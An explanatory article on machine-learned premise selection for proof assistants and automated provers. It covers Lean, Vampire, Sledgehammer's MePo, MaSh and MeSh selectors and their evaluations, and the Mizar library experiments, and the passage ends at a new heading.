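# Machine-learned premise selection and automated proof search for mathematics and software

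## Proof assistants, automated provers and the choice of lemmas

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a proof that people write in a formal language. Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on the first one, Automath, in 1967. Its successors include Isabelle, Mizar, HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Mathematicians use them for theorems whose proofs are too long to check reliably by eye, such as the four colour theorem. Engineers use them to prove that software or hardware meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do.

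Each proof assistant comes with a library of statements that earlier users have proved, and new proofs almost always cite some of them by name. These libraries are now large. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, collected 265,348 theorems and definitions from Lean's main library, Mathlib, and two smaller collections it builds on. A premise is a lemma or definition that a proof may use. Premise selection means ranking the available premises by how useful they are likely to be for proving a given statement, then keeping the best ones. A program that does this is called a selector. Early selectors compared the symbols in two formulas, while most newer ones learn from the proofs already in the library. Selectors pass their suggestions to automated provers (programs that search for a proof without human guidance), language models and people.

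### A formal proof, step by step

Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, the proof runs: if a is twice some number m, and b is twice some number n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is again twice a number. In Lean it can look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
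  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  refine ⟨m + n, ?_⟩
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `by` is the statement, where ∃ means "there is". At `by`, Lean displays a goal, the statement still to be proved together with the available hypotheses. Each line after `by` is a tactic, a command that closes a goal or turns it into simpler ones. The first two tactics name the numbers m and n. The third supplies m + n as k, which leaves the goal a + b = 2 * (m + n). The last replaces a and b with 2 * m and 2 * n, then multiplies out the bracket using the library lemma `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides are then identical, so no goal remains.

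In 1954 Martin Davis programmed a decision procedure for the arithmetic of addition on a vacuum-tube computer, and by his own account its great triumph was to prove this same statement. His procedure needed no library, whereas the Lean proof uses a library lemma about multiplying out brackets, and its author had to know that the lemma exists and what it is called. That is easy for elementary arithmetic, but in a proof about measure theory or a cryptographic protocol, finding the right lemma can take longer than writing the step that uses it.

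In Lean, each tactic builds part of a proof term, which is a complete record of the inferences. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks every inference in the finished term, so the tactics themselves need not be trusted. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, gives a small example in which a two-line tactic proof that Q follows from "P implies Q" and P produces the term `fun f p => f p`, a function that takes the two hypotheses and applies the first to the second. Longer terms refer to lemmas by name, so a library also records which lemmas each theorem's proof used, and learned selectors train on that record.

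### How an automated prover searches

Many automated provers work by saturation. The best known is probably Vampire, which according to *The Vampire Diary* (2025) solved more problems than any rival in every division of the provers' competition CASC-J12. *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (2026) describes the procedure in three steps. The prover first assumes that the goal is false and writes this assumption as clauses, which are statements of the form "this or that". It then adds the premises, also as clauses. Finally, it repeatedly chooses clauses from the set, applies an inference rule to them and adds the result. If it derives a contradiction, the goal cannot be false while the premises are true, so the goal follows from the premises.

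*Lean on Vampire Proofs* (Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues, 2026) includes Vampire's solution to a textbook exercise, which is to prove that a group is commutative if every element is its own inverse. Vampire receives the premises x(yz) = (xy)z, ex = x and xx = e, where e is the identity element, plus the negated goal, ab ≠ ba for two particular elements a and b. It derives x(xy) = y, then xe = x, then y(xy) = x, and from these xy = yx. The last equation turns ab ≠ ba into ab ≠ ab, which is false, so the search ends. The printed proof has 15 lines, but its step numbers go up to 250. Most of the missing numbers presumably belong to consequences that Vampire derived but did not need.

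Extra premises slow the search by producing more of these by-products. Most inference rules combine two clauses. Ten clauses form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and every pair that fits together yields a new clause, which can combine with all the others in the next round. An irrelevant premise therefore adds its own consequences, and then whatever follows from combining those with the other clauses. Provers limit this growth with techniques such as orderings that restrict which inferences they may make and tests that delete redundant clauses, but these don't reduce it enough to make searching with a whole library practical.

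*Hammering towards QED*, a 2016 survey by Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, reports a 2010 test on 1,000 theorems from the Mizar library, in which the problems contained 40,898 formulas on average. Without premise selection, the prover E solved 21 of the problems within 30 seconds. With a strict filter that kept only formulas linked to the goal through their rarer symbols, it solved 153.

Much smaller numbers of irrelevant premises also do harm. In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) took steps from human proofs in HOL Light that the tactic MESON, a small first-order prover, is known to complete. They added randomly chosen premises and allowed one second per attempt. MESON succeeded 99.5% of the time with one extra premise and 87.3% with eight, but only 53% with sixteen and 6% with thirty-two. The exact figures will not carry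 over to Vampire, because MESON does not use saturation and one second is short, but they show how suddenly the success rate can fall.

Leaving out a necessary premise makes a proof impossible, however long the prover runs. Without xx = e, the two remaining premises in the group example hold in every group, including non-commutative ones such as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, so ab ≠ ba no longer contradicts them. *Interactive Visualization of Saturation Attempts in Vampire* (2020) lists the ways a run can end. Vampire finds a contradiction, or it has nothing left to derive (in which case the goal does not follow from the premises), or it hits the time or memory limit and the question stays open. With a large set of premises, the last outcome is the likely one, and the user can't tell from it whether a premise is missing or the theorem is merely hard.

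Here, a lemma is necessary only if the goal does not follow from the other selected premises. If a missing lemma follows from those premises, the prover can in principle derive it again, but the search takes longer.

### The three stages of a hammer

A hammer makes this kind of search available inside a proof assistant. The user calls it on a goal and, if it succeeds, gets back a proof of that goal. It works in three stages: premise selection, translation and reconstruction.

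The number of premises a selector should keep depends on the prover. Blanchette and colleagues describe provers that can handle hundreds, whereas LeanHammer, Zhu and colleagues' hammer for Lean, did best when it sent 16 to its external prover.

Translation is necessary because proof assistants use richer logics than most automated provers. Isabelle can express "there is a function f such that f(x) = x", but first-order logic cannot quantify over functions. The translator therefore treats f as an ordinary object and writes app(f, x) for the result of applying f to x. Types are harder to translate. Blanchette and colleagues report that spelling out the type of every term makes the formulas so bulky that the provers almost stop, but without types a prover may "prove" false statements.

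Reconstruction turns the prover's result into a proof that the kernel accepts. One method replays the proof inference by inference. Bodingbauer and colleagues do this for Vampire proofs in Lean, which accepted 98% of the proofs for problems already in clause form and 85% for general first-order problems. Most of the others failed because Lean ran out of time. A cruder method keeps only the list of premises the proof used and has a weaker prover inside the proof assistant find a new proof from that short list, so the strong external prover serves as a very precise second premise selector.

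Zhu and colleagues trace how LeanHammer proves that y equals the greatest common divisor of x and y, up to a factor such as −1, exactly when y divides x. The selector returns a ranked list of 32 premises, and Aesop, a Lean search tool, splits the theorem into its two directions. For the first direction, LeanHammer sends the top 16 premises to the external prover Zipperposition, which finds a proof using only the premises ranked 1st and 6th. Duper, a prover that runs inside Lean, then proves the goal from those two. Zipperposition fails on the second direction because the lemma that begins the proof is ranked 18th, two places below the cutoff. By that lemma, two elements are equal up to such a factor if each divides the other. LeanHammer still finds the proof because Aesop also tries all 32 premises directly as proof steps.

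### Why nobody has to trust the suggestions

Even if a selector is a neural network with unpredictable errors, it can suggest only definitions and lemmas that the kernel has already accepted, so a bad suggestion is irrelevant rather than false. A bug in the prover or a careless translation can still produce a faulty proof, but that proof then fails at reconstruction. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer, relied on this check for years. Its translation of types was unsound until 2011, and users tolerated the occasional spurious proof because Isabelle rechecked the results.

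Lean's reference manual makes the same argument for tactics. Each tactic produces a term that the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system's soundness. This protection is lost if the user accepts the external prover's answer without reconstructing the proof, which some systems allow but many users refuse to do. Even with reconstruction, the user relies on the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement meaning what its author intended, but a selector that only ranks lemmas affects none of these.

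A wrong suggestion wastes time by enlarging the search. In a list of fixed length, it may also take the place of a lemma that the proof needs.

### Suggestions for tactics, language models and people

An external prover tries to finish the whole goal at once, so it needs every premise for the rest of the proof. A single tactic needs only the premises for the next step, and some tactics tolerate extra ones well. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, HOL Light's rewriting tactic gave an unchanged result 73% of the time with 32 random extra premises, whereas MESON rarely succeeded with that many. Whether a system must find premises for the whole proof or only the next step also affects its training. ReProver, an earlier system for Lean, learned to find premises for the next tactic, which Zhu and colleagues give as one reason for its weaker results inside their hammer.

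A language model receives the suggested lemmas as text and writes the next tactic or a whole proof. It may know other lemmas from its training and can sometimes state and prove a missing one, so it may succeed even if the list is incomplete. A person reads perhaps the first ten entries. A lemma close to the needed one also helps them, because it shows the library's name for a notion and where the related lemmas are. Blanchette and colleagues consider lemma search useful on its own, particularly for proof assistants whose logic is hard to translate for automated provers.

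### Recall and proof rate

Researchers usually score a selector against existing proofs. Recall@k is the share of the premises in a known proof that appear among the first k suggestions. If a proof needs two lemmas and the selector ranks them 3rd and 40th, recall@16 is 50%, but no prover can build a proof from the first 16 suggestions because one necessary lemma is missing. A prover needs full recall, with all the required premises among the first k, so k must be at least the rank of the lowest-placed one. Bansal and colleagues measured this rank for a simple text-search formula on HOL Light proofs. On average, it was about a quarter of the way down a list of roughly 10,000 available premises.

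Average recall can hide whether a selector finds all the lemmas a proof needs. Suppose 100 theorems need two lemmas each. A selector that finds exactly one lemma for every theorem has an average recall of 50%, and so does one that finds both lemmas for 50 theorems and neither for the rest. But only the second selector gives the prover a complete set for any theorem.

Longer proofs make full recall much harder. If a proof needs five lemmas and the selector finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it finds all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To find all five 80% of the time, it would have to find each one about 96% of the time. Independence is probably a pessimistic assumption, since a selector will tend to find or miss lemmas about the same notion together. The calculation also assumes there is only one proof. Blanchette and colleagues describe a 2005 test on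 the Mizar library in which 329 of 2,408 machine-found proofs cited fewer library facts than the human originals. A selector can therefore miss a lemma from the known proof and still supply enough for another.

The deciding measure is the proof rate, the share of test theorems for which the system finds a complete, checked proof within set limits. For LeanHammer, these were 10 seconds per call to the external prover and 300 seconds per theorem. Proof rates from different libraries or under different limits are not comparable.

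To separate the selector's failures from the prover's, experimenters also run the prover on ground-truth premises, which are those used in the existing human proof. Blanchette and colleagues put the success rate with such premises at 40–50% on the Mizar and HOL Light libraries, compared with 2% for E on Mizar with no premise selection. A better selector could close most of that gap, and alternative proofs may raise the success rate somewhat further. But half or more of the theorems remained unproved even when the prover had the right lemmas. Research on learned selectors has been working out, one library at a time, how much proof search gains from better ranking and what other improvements it needs.

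## Sledgehammer: from counting symbols to learning from past proofs

Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer, had been in use for about six years before its selector learned anything from users' proofs. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, traces the tool to a conversation with Andrei Voronkov, the architect of Vampire, very likely at a conference in 2001. Voronkov suggested combining Vampire with Isabelle. In a 2003 grant proposal, Paulson argued that a proof assistant should no longer be idle between commands, and that automated provers should work on the open goals in the background. By 2005 the Cambridge team had added that users should not have to choose lemmas, that Isabelle should not rely on the provers being correct, and that the user should receive each proof as source text.

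Jia Meng, Claire Quigley and Kong Woei Susanto worked on the project with Paulson, and a full version ran in 2007. They never managed to translate the external provers' proofs into Isabelle proofs. Instead, they gave Metis the lemmas those proofs used. Metis is a much weaker prover that Joe Hurd had designed to run inside a proof assistant. A group in Munich, including Jasmin Blanchette, Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow, later rebuilt the prototype, tested it on a large scale and connected more provers.

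These improvements left the selector almost untouched. It was still MePo, short for Meng–Paulson, which compares symbols and has no memory of earlier proofs.

### One call, from goal to rebuilt proof

Kühlwein, Blanchette and colleagues, in *MaSh*, the 2013 paper that introduced Sledgehammer's learned selector, follow a call on this goal about lists:

`map f xs = ys ⟹ zip (rev xs) (rev ys) = rev (zip xs ys)`

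Here `map f xs` applies f to every element of xs, `rev` reverses a list, and `zip` pairs up the elements of two lists. The goal is to show that reversing both lists and then pairing them gives the same result as pairing them and then reversing the result. The equation can fail for lists of different lengths, because `zip` drops the surplus elements. With xs = [1, 2] and ys = [a], the left side is [(2, a)] and the right side is [(1, a)]. The proof therefore needs two library lemmas: `zip_rev`, which is the equation for lists of equal length, and `length_map`, which states that `map f xs` is as long as xs.

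When the user calls Sledgehammer, MePo ranks the available lemmas and keeps 1,000. Sledgehammer translates the goal and the top-ranked lemmas for several automated provers, which it runs in parallel. Within the default time limit of 30 seconds, each prover makes several shorter attempts with different numbers of lemmas. SPASS, for example, gets between 50 and 1,000, depending on the attempt.

The prover E quickly finds a proof using `zip_rev` and `length_map`, which MePo ranked 4th and 16th. Provers often cite lemmas they did not need, so Sledgehammer calls the prover again with subsets of the cited lemmas until it can remove no more. It then suggests a line such as `by (metis length_map zip_rev)`, so the user does not need to know beforehand that either lemma exists. One click inserts the line into the file, where Metis proves the goal again through Isabelle's kernel.

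### MePo: counting shared symbols

MePo starts by treating the symbols in the goal as relevant. It scores each lemma at roughly r/(r + i), where r is the number of relevant symbols in the lemma and i is the number of irrelevant ones. It selects every lemma with a score of 1 and some of the next best, adds their symbols to the relevant set, and scores the remaining lemmas again. It repeats this until it has enough lemmas.

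In the list example, the relevant symbols are at first `map`, `zip` and `rev`. The lemma `rev_map`, which relates reversing to mapping, contains only `rev` and `map`, so it scores 1. `zip_rev` also contains `length`, so it scores 2/3, and `length_map` scores 1/2. Once MePo has selected `zip_rev`, `length` becomes relevant and the score of `length_map` rises to 1. The real program refines this formula, for instance by giving rare symbols more weight than common ones and by putting lemmas the user explicitly attached to the goal first.

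MePo works best if the goal contains a rare symbol. If all the symbols are common, hundreds of lemmas look equally good. It can also miss a lemma that is obviously needed, as Kühlwein and colleagues show with a goal from Paulson's verification of cryptographic protocols:

`used [] ⊆ used evs`

The set `used evs` contains the message parts in use after the list of events `evs`, and `[]` is the empty list. The goal is therefore to prove that every part in use before any events is still in use after `evs`. A direct proof uses four lemmas. `used_Nil` describes `used []` as a union, over all agents, of the parts of each agent's initial knowledge. `UN_iff` reduces membership in a union to membership in one of its sets. `initState_into_used` places every part of an agent's initial knowledge in `used evs`, and `subsetI` proves that one set lies inside another by checking each element.

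MePo ranked `used_Nil` 6,807th and `initState_into_used` 6,808th, far too low for any prover to receive them. Both contain symbols for initial knowledge and message parts that do not occur in the goal. By the simple formula, `used_Nil` scores 2/5 because it has two relevant symbols and three irrelevant ones. MePo also adds symbols from the lemmas it selects first to the relevant set, and then favours other lemmas that share those symbols. Kühlwein and colleagues call this starvation.

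### A selector that needs no set-up

MaSh (Machine Learning for Sledgehammer) ranks lemmas by how people and provers have used them in earlier proofs. Learned selectors already existed for the Mizar and HOL Light libraries, but they ran mainly on remote servers and were trained on a central library. An Isabelle user's most useful lemmas are often in their own unfinished files, which such a server does not have.

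Kühlwein and colleagues therefore required that MaSh need no configuration, extra clicks, or maintenance, and add no overhead for people who do not use Sledgehammer. MaSh runs on the user's machine and learns only when the user calls Sledgehammer. In the 2013 version, the first call took about 10 seconds to learn some 10,000 background lemmas, and later calls added only what was new. A ranking took about one second. If an automated prover succeeded, MaSh learned from that proof immediately.

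Users also rename, move and delete lemmas. MaSh keeps what it learned about a deleted lemma, and Sledgehammer ignores the lemma if MaSh suggests it. MaSh treats a renamed lemma as new. This loses some information, but Kühlwein and colleagues preferred keeping slightly outdated information to relearning from scratch after every change.

### What MaSh learns from

MaSh describes each statement by a set of features. The simplest are the constants in it, such as `map`. Others are small patterns, such as `map` applied to the result of `transpose`, which preserve some of the formula's structure. There are also features for types, the file a lemma comes from, and whether it is local to the current proof. In the 2013 version, variables fixed in the current proof had weight 20, constants and their patterns 16, locality 8, and types, files and most other features 2.

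Each training example pairs a theorem's features with the lemmas used in its proof, which Isabelle records. MaSh leaves out most of the lemmas that Isabelle's definition commands generate automatically, because their proofs are highly technical. It also ignores any proof that depends on more than 20 lemmas. One arithmetic procedure routinely uses over 200, which are a poor guide to what a person would need. MaSh also treats every lemma as if it had been used to prove itself, so it can match even an unused lemma to a similar goal.

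A proof may use only lemmas that come before it, either earlier in the same file or in files that the file builds on. MaSh records this order as a graph and ranks only the lemmas visible from the current goal. Without this restriction, it could suggest a later lemma whose proof depends on the goal.

### The formula, with a ranking by hand

For a goal with features f₁, …, fₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, MaSh computes the following score for each visible lemma:

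r = ln P + Σ wⱼ ln(π pⱼ / P) + Σ wⱼ σ

P is the number of proofs that used the lemma, and pⱼ is the number of those whose theorem had feature fⱼ. The first sum covers the goal's features with pⱼ > 0, and the second covers those with pⱼ = 0. The constants π = 10 and σ = −15 come from experiments. When MaSh first learns a lemma, it sets P, and pⱼ for each of the lemma's own features, to τ = 20, as if the lemma had been used 20 times to prove itself.

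This is a version of naive Bayes, a standard method for estimating probabilities from counts. The fraction pⱼ/P estimates how likely a theorem is to have feature fⱼ if its proof uses the lemma. The method is called naive because it treats the features as independent, so their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add.

Consider `used [] ⊆ used evs` again, with only two features, `used` and ⊆, each of weight 16. The counts here are invented. Suppose 80 earlier proofs used `UN_iff`, 3 of them for theorems about `used` and 12 for theorems containing ⊆. No proof has yet used `initState_into_used`. The third candidate, `subset_refl`, is the fact that every set is a subset of itself. Suppose 200 proofs used it, 150 of them for theorems containing ⊆ and none for theorems about `used`.

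| Lemma | Simple MePo score | P | p for `used` | p for ⊆ | MaSh score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `UN_iff` | 0 | 100 | 3 | 12 | −11.7 |
| `initState_into_used` | 1/4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −200.2 |
| `subset_refl` | 1 | 220 | 0 | 170 | −201.9 |

For `UN_iff`, the calculation is ln 100 + 16 ln(10 × 3/100) + 16 ln(10 × 12/100) = 4.6 − 19.3 + 2.9, which is about −11.7. The other two each lack one feature, which lowers each score by 16 × 15 = 240 points. A matching feature of the same weight can add at most 16 ln 10, or about 37.

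The two methods rank these lemmas in opposite orders. `UN_iff` has no symbol in common with the goal, so its initial MePo score is 0, but three earlier proofs about `used` are enough for MaSh to rank it first. The formula also penalizes new lemmas heavily. If one earlier proof of a theorem with both features had used `initState_into_used`, that lemma's score would rise from −200.2 to about 28. On the real library, all four lemmas that the proof needs were among MaSh's first 45 suggestions.

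### MeSh: combining the two rankings

The newest lemmas are often the ones a user needs next, but MaSh has the least data on them. Sledgehammer therefore combines MaSh's ranking with a second one, which ranks lemmas by how close they are to the goal in the file. It converts each rank into a rough probability that the lemma will appear in a proof, then averages the two probabilities with weight 0.8 for MaSh and 0.2 for closeness.

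MeSh combines this enriched version of MaSh with MePo in the same way, giving each a weight of 0.5. The probabilities fall steeply with rank, so a lemma ranked first counts as about 15 times as likely to be useful as one ranked 50th. If one selector ranks a lemma first and the other ignores it, the lemma still gets half of 15, or 7.5, compared with 1 for a lemma that both rank 50th. A lemma that either selector ranks very high therefore stays near the top of the combined list. For the `used` goal, where MePo had failed, MeSh ranked all four lemmas among its first 77.

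### The 2013 evaluation

Kühlwein and colleagues tested the selectors on 2,787 lemmas from the Isabelle projects Auth (cryptographic protocols), Jinja (a Java-like language) and Probability (measure and probability theory). They went through each project in order and let MaSh learn only from earlier lemmas, as if a user were trying Sledgehammer on each lemma before proving it by hand.

They first measured how many suggestions it took, on average, to include every lemma of a known proof. If the first 1,024 did not include them all, they counted 1,025. They used two sets of known proofs, one written by people and one found by Vampire.

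| Project and source of proofs | MePo | MaSh | MeSh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auth, people | 430 | 190 | 142 |
| Jinja, people | 472 | 307 | 250 |
| Probability, people | 742 | 384 | 336 |
| Auth, Vampire | 119 | 198 | 68 |
| Jinja, Vampire | 163 | 241 | 84 |
| Probability, Vampire | 428 | 368 | 221 |

MaSh needed far fewer suggestions than MePo to cover the human proofs, but on Auth and Jinja it needed more to cover Vampire's. The comparison on Vampire's proofs is biased towards MePo, because Vampire had found them with the help of MePo's suggestions. MeSh did best in every row.

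They then ran E, Vampire and Z3 for 10 seconds each on lists of 16 to 1,024 lemmas, and counted a theorem as solved if any of the three found a proof. MaSh's best result was 44.8% of theorems solved, with 128 lemmas per problem, compared with 38.2% for MePo, with 256. MaSh's better ranking allowed shorter lists, which also made the provers' search easier. MeSh added a few more percentage points, mostly on the shortest lists.

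With MePo's lists, the provers solved 46.3% of the theorems, counting a theorem as solved if a list of any length worked. Adding lists from MaSh and MeSh raised this to 62.7%. On Probability, the hardest project, the rate rose from 27.1% to 47.2%. Part of the increase comes from extra attempts, since each additional selector gives the provers more lists to try.

The overall success rate fell when MaSh learned from machine-found proofs instead of human ones. Kühlwein and colleagues had expected it to rise, because machine-found proofs are usually shorter and earlier research had found that provers benefit from examples by similar provers. Vampire did better with its own proofs, but E and Z3 did better with the human ones. A prover's proofs partly reflect its own way of searching, so lemmas that suit one prover may not suit another. Sledgehammer runs several provers at once, and in this test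 the losses with E and Z3 outweighed the gain with Vampire.

The gain was smaller on Judgment Day, a set of 1,268 goals that developers had used since 2010 to measure Sledgehammer. With four provers and a 60-second limit, the success rate rose from 65.6% with MePo to 69.8% with MeSh. MaSh alone reached only 63.0%. Z3 improved the most, from 53.0% to 60.8% with MeSh, while Vampire went from 55.3% to 56.0%.

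Kühlwein and colleagues suggest that MaSh had too little relevant material to learn from. The Judgment Day goals come from small theories, and MaSh had trained only on the background libraries that these theories import. One theory, about a security protocol, appears in both tests. In the first test, MaSh reached it after seeing proofs about several other protocols, including four versions of Kerberos, but it had not seen those proofs in Judgment Day. Developers had also spent years tuning MePo and the rest of Sledgehammer on the Judgment Day goals, which gave MePo an advantage it would not have on a new project.

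### The 2016 version and its use on seL4

Three years later, *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL*, by Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues, described a substantially revised MaSh. It weights each feature by rarity, using the logarithm of the ratio of all facts to those with the feature. A feature that every fact has gets weight 0, while one that occurs in 1 of 10,000 facts gets 9.2. The new naive Bayes formula also lowers a lemma's score if the goal lacks features that were typical of the lemma's earlier uses.

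The revision added a second learning method, k nearest neighbours, which finds the k known facts most similar to the goal and recommends the lemmas used in their proofs. Each neighbour divides its support among the lemmas in its own proof, so a lemma receives more support from a two-lemma proof than from a ten-lemma proof. The neighbour itself also receives support, since a similar statement may be directly useful. By default, MaSh combines both methods.

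On 4,896 lemmas from six projects, MePo solved 48.5% with lists of any length, and all the selectors together solved 66.1%. With the same provers and list lengths as MePo, MaSh with naive Bayes alone solved 60.3%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from using a better selector rather than from extra attempts. On an updated Judgment Day set of 1,230 goals, MeSh solved 919 and MePo 801, a much larger difference than in 2013.

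The best combinations solved 84.3% of the problems from Auth but only 53.5% of those from Probability. It is harder to tell why the rest failed. In a preliminary test, Blanchette and colleagues ran 15 provers or prover versions on 1,200 problems. Together these proved 476 and showed that another 49 did not follow from the premises as translated, but they could do neither for the remaining 675.

The engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system microkernel, gave MaSh a more demanding test. With the whole project loaded, Isabelle held almost 59,000 facts, and MaSh took 120 seconds to rank them, four times as long as Sledgehammer normally runs in total. MePo took 50 seconds. Much of MaSh's time went into secondary tasks, such as removing duplicate formulas and reading a few enormous proofs. After the developers optimised or dropped these tasks, MaSh took 12.5 seconds.

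The original MaSh was also a separate Python program, and people who switched between versions of Isabelle often corrupted their data. Cezary Kaliszyk wrote a replacement in Standard ML, the language of most of Isabelle, which removed the need for Python. The tool met the requirement of working without maintenance only after this change. Blanchette (2014) then announced in *enabled MaSh by default* that Sledgehammer would use MaSh and MeSh alongside MePo as standard.

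Between September 2013 and June 2014, 23 seL4 users let Sledgehammer log their calls to the older Python version. Sledgehammer found proofs for 36% of the 3,166 goals they tried, with rates of 38% for users of MeSh and 33% for users of MePo. The difference is weak evidence that learning helps, because users chose their own selector and one person accounted for more than half of the MeSh goals. The overall rate is low partly because the work was unfinished, and a goal may be false until its author corrects the specification or adds a missing lemma. The logs suggest that users often made such changes and then called Sledgehammer again.

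### Sledgehammer in 2025 and 2026

Blanchette's *Hammering Away* (2025), the manual for Isabelle2025, still describes the same three selectors. The default setting, "smart", combines MePo, MaSh and MeSh. MaSh uses both naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. Provers typically receive 50 to 1,000 lemmas. An optional automatic mode, which tries each new theorem for a few seconds, uses only MePo.

Since then, most published changes have concerned other parts of the tool. Isabelle's home page lists improvements to Sledgehammer and its external provers for Isabelle2025-2, released in January 2026. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Makarius, 2026) describes better handling of the facts that users attach to a goal, but no new selector. The final version was due on 24 October 2026.

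*Sledgehammering Without ATPs*, a short paper from 2025, compares the selectors on 1,000 goals, using one external prover with a 10-second limit and only 32 lemmas. MeSh solved 32.4%, MePo 30.1% and MaSh 24.4%. As on Judgment Day, MaSh did worse alone than in combination, perhaps for a similar reason, since these too are individual goals rather than whole lemmas.

With its usual provers and 30 seconds, Sledgehammer solved 72.1% of 5,000 goals from Isabelle's libraries. Many of these were easy steps within longer proofs, and Isabelle's own tactics solved 28.5% of them without any suggested lemmas. Another version passes suggested lemmas straight to these tactics, a design inspired by Magnushammer, whose neural selector requires much more computing power. This version solved 46.8% of the goals by itself and 74.6% when combined with the usual provers. It can succeed where external provers fail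 because some goals are easy for Isabelle's tactics once they have the right lemmas.

Language models now use Sledgehammer as well. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) lets a model name lemmas for the selector to prefer or avoid. Sledgehammer treats the names as hints and ignores any that don't match an existing lemma. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a model first searches for a proof by itself. If it fails, Sledgehammer tries the most promising goals left over from the search. Sledgehammer performs poorly on the original software theorems, but the model's steps often leave a simpler goal that it can prove.

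## The Mizar library: from 40 to 58 percent proved without help

Two large experiments, ten years apart, used the same version of the Mizar library, so their results show more clearly how much automation improved in a decade than Sledgehammer's published success rates do. Those rates are hard to compare because they come from different goals, provers and time limits.

Mizar dates from 1973. Its users write proofs in a language meant to resemble ordinary mathematical prose, and a committee reviews additions to the library. The version tested contains 57,897 theorems, including unnamed top-level lemmas, and about 90,000 other formulas that a proof may need. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), in *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, tried to prove all the theorems automatically for the system's 40th anniversary. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023), in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, tried again for the 50th.

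Keeping the library version fixed matters because newer theorems differ in difficulty from older ones. Given the premises of the human proofs and 120 seconds, the prover E proves 38.2% of the theorems in this version but only 34.3% of those in a later, larger one. Changing the version could therefore shift a success rate by several percentage points even if the methods stayed the same.

Both experiments have two settings. In the hammer setting, a selector chooses premises from everything that precedes the theorem in the library. In the easier setting, the prover receives the premises of the human proof. A Mizar proof cites 12 facts on average, but Mizar's checker also uses many facts about types that the author never mentions. The translation adds these facts, so the average problem in the easier setting has 328 formulas.

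A theorem counts as proved once an external prover proves its translation. Kaliszyk and Urban had no advanced reconstruction tool for Mizar, but they inspected a dozen of the most surprising proofs and found that Mizar could replay them all.

### The 2013 experiment

The best earlier result in the hammer setting was 18% of theorems proved, by Vampire with 200 premises chosen by naive Bayes. Kaliszyk and Urban tried 70 methods on a sample of 1,930 theorems. They then chose 14 complementary methods and ran them on the whole library, giving each method 30 seconds per theorem, or 420 seconds for all 14. The best single method proved 27.3% of the theorems, and all 14 together proved 40.6%.

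The selectors learned mainly from machine-found proofs, collected in rounds. Vampire first proved 48% of the theorems from the premises used in the human-written proofs. Selectors trained on those proofs then suggested new lists of premises, which led to more proofs to train on. After six rounds, 55.6% of the theorems had an automatic proof, and the final test raised this to 56.2%.

The theorems proved automatically were mostly the easier ones. About 55% of the named theorems had automatic proofs, but their human proofs made up only 23% of the lines. One of the exceptions had a 534-line human proof, which repeated the whole argument of an earlier theorem. The automatic proof needed only five facts because the prover used a symmetry between the two theorems.

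### Selectors that compare goals and premises

The 2023 experiment refined the two methods in MaSh, k nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. A fixed k causes problems for nearest neighbours because the proofs of the 20 most similar theorems may cite too few lemmas to fill the list, while a much larger k brings in theorems barely related to the goal. The new version starts with a small k and increases it until the neighbours' proofs cite enough lemmas.

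Naive Bayes used richer features, which included symbols, chains of nested symbols, whole subterms, and patterns that two terms have in common. For example, the most specific pattern common to a + 0 and b + 0 is x + 0. Such a pattern can link a goal to a lemma even if they share no complete term.

Other selectors score each pair of goal and premise. One of them uses decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the pair's features and output a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Scoring every statement in the library this way would take too long, so the nearest-neighbour method first picks 512 candidates. In training, the premises of known proofs serve as positive examples and the other candidates as negative ones, so the trees learn to correct the nearest-neighbour method's mistakes in particular.

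The first neural selector, *DeepMath* (2016), by Irving, Szegedy and colleagues, also classified pairs. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024), it used convolutional and recurrent networks to turn the theorem and the premise into embeddings, lists of numbers from which the program predicted whether the premise was useful. This removed the need to design features by hand. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019), by Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, describes the DeepMath dataset, which has 32,524 Mizar theorems, each with an average of eight useful and eight useless premises. Telling these apart is much easier than finding the useful premises in a whole library. A classifier that wrongly accepts 5% of useless premises would accept, on average, fewer than one of the eight, but it would accept 2,500 from a library with 50,000 useless premises.

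The 2023 experiment used a graph neural network designed by Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban as a selector. The program puts the goal and all 512 candidates into one graph, with a node for each clause, term and symbol, and edges that link a term to its parts. Each node starts with numbers that depend only on its kind. In every round, the network updates a node's numbers using those of its neighbours. After several rounds, the numbers for a premise reflect both the symbols it shares with the goal and the other candidates that use those symbols. With the same prover, lists from the graph network led to 1,089 proofs, compared with 870 for the nearest-neighbour selector.

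Jakubův and colleagues also merged rankings. If n selectors rank a lemma r₁, …, rₙ and have weights w₁, …, wₙ, the lemma's combined rank is

1 / (w₁/r₁ + … + wₙ/rₙ)

With two equally weighted selectors, a lemma ranked 1st by one and 100th by the other gets a combined rank of about 2, while a lemma ranked 10th by both gets 10. As in MeSh, a high rank from one selector is enough to keep a lemma near the top. The best combination of four selectors had a recall@100 of 91.5% on held-out theorems, compared with 87.5% for the best version of naive Bayes alone.

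### Picking premises one after another

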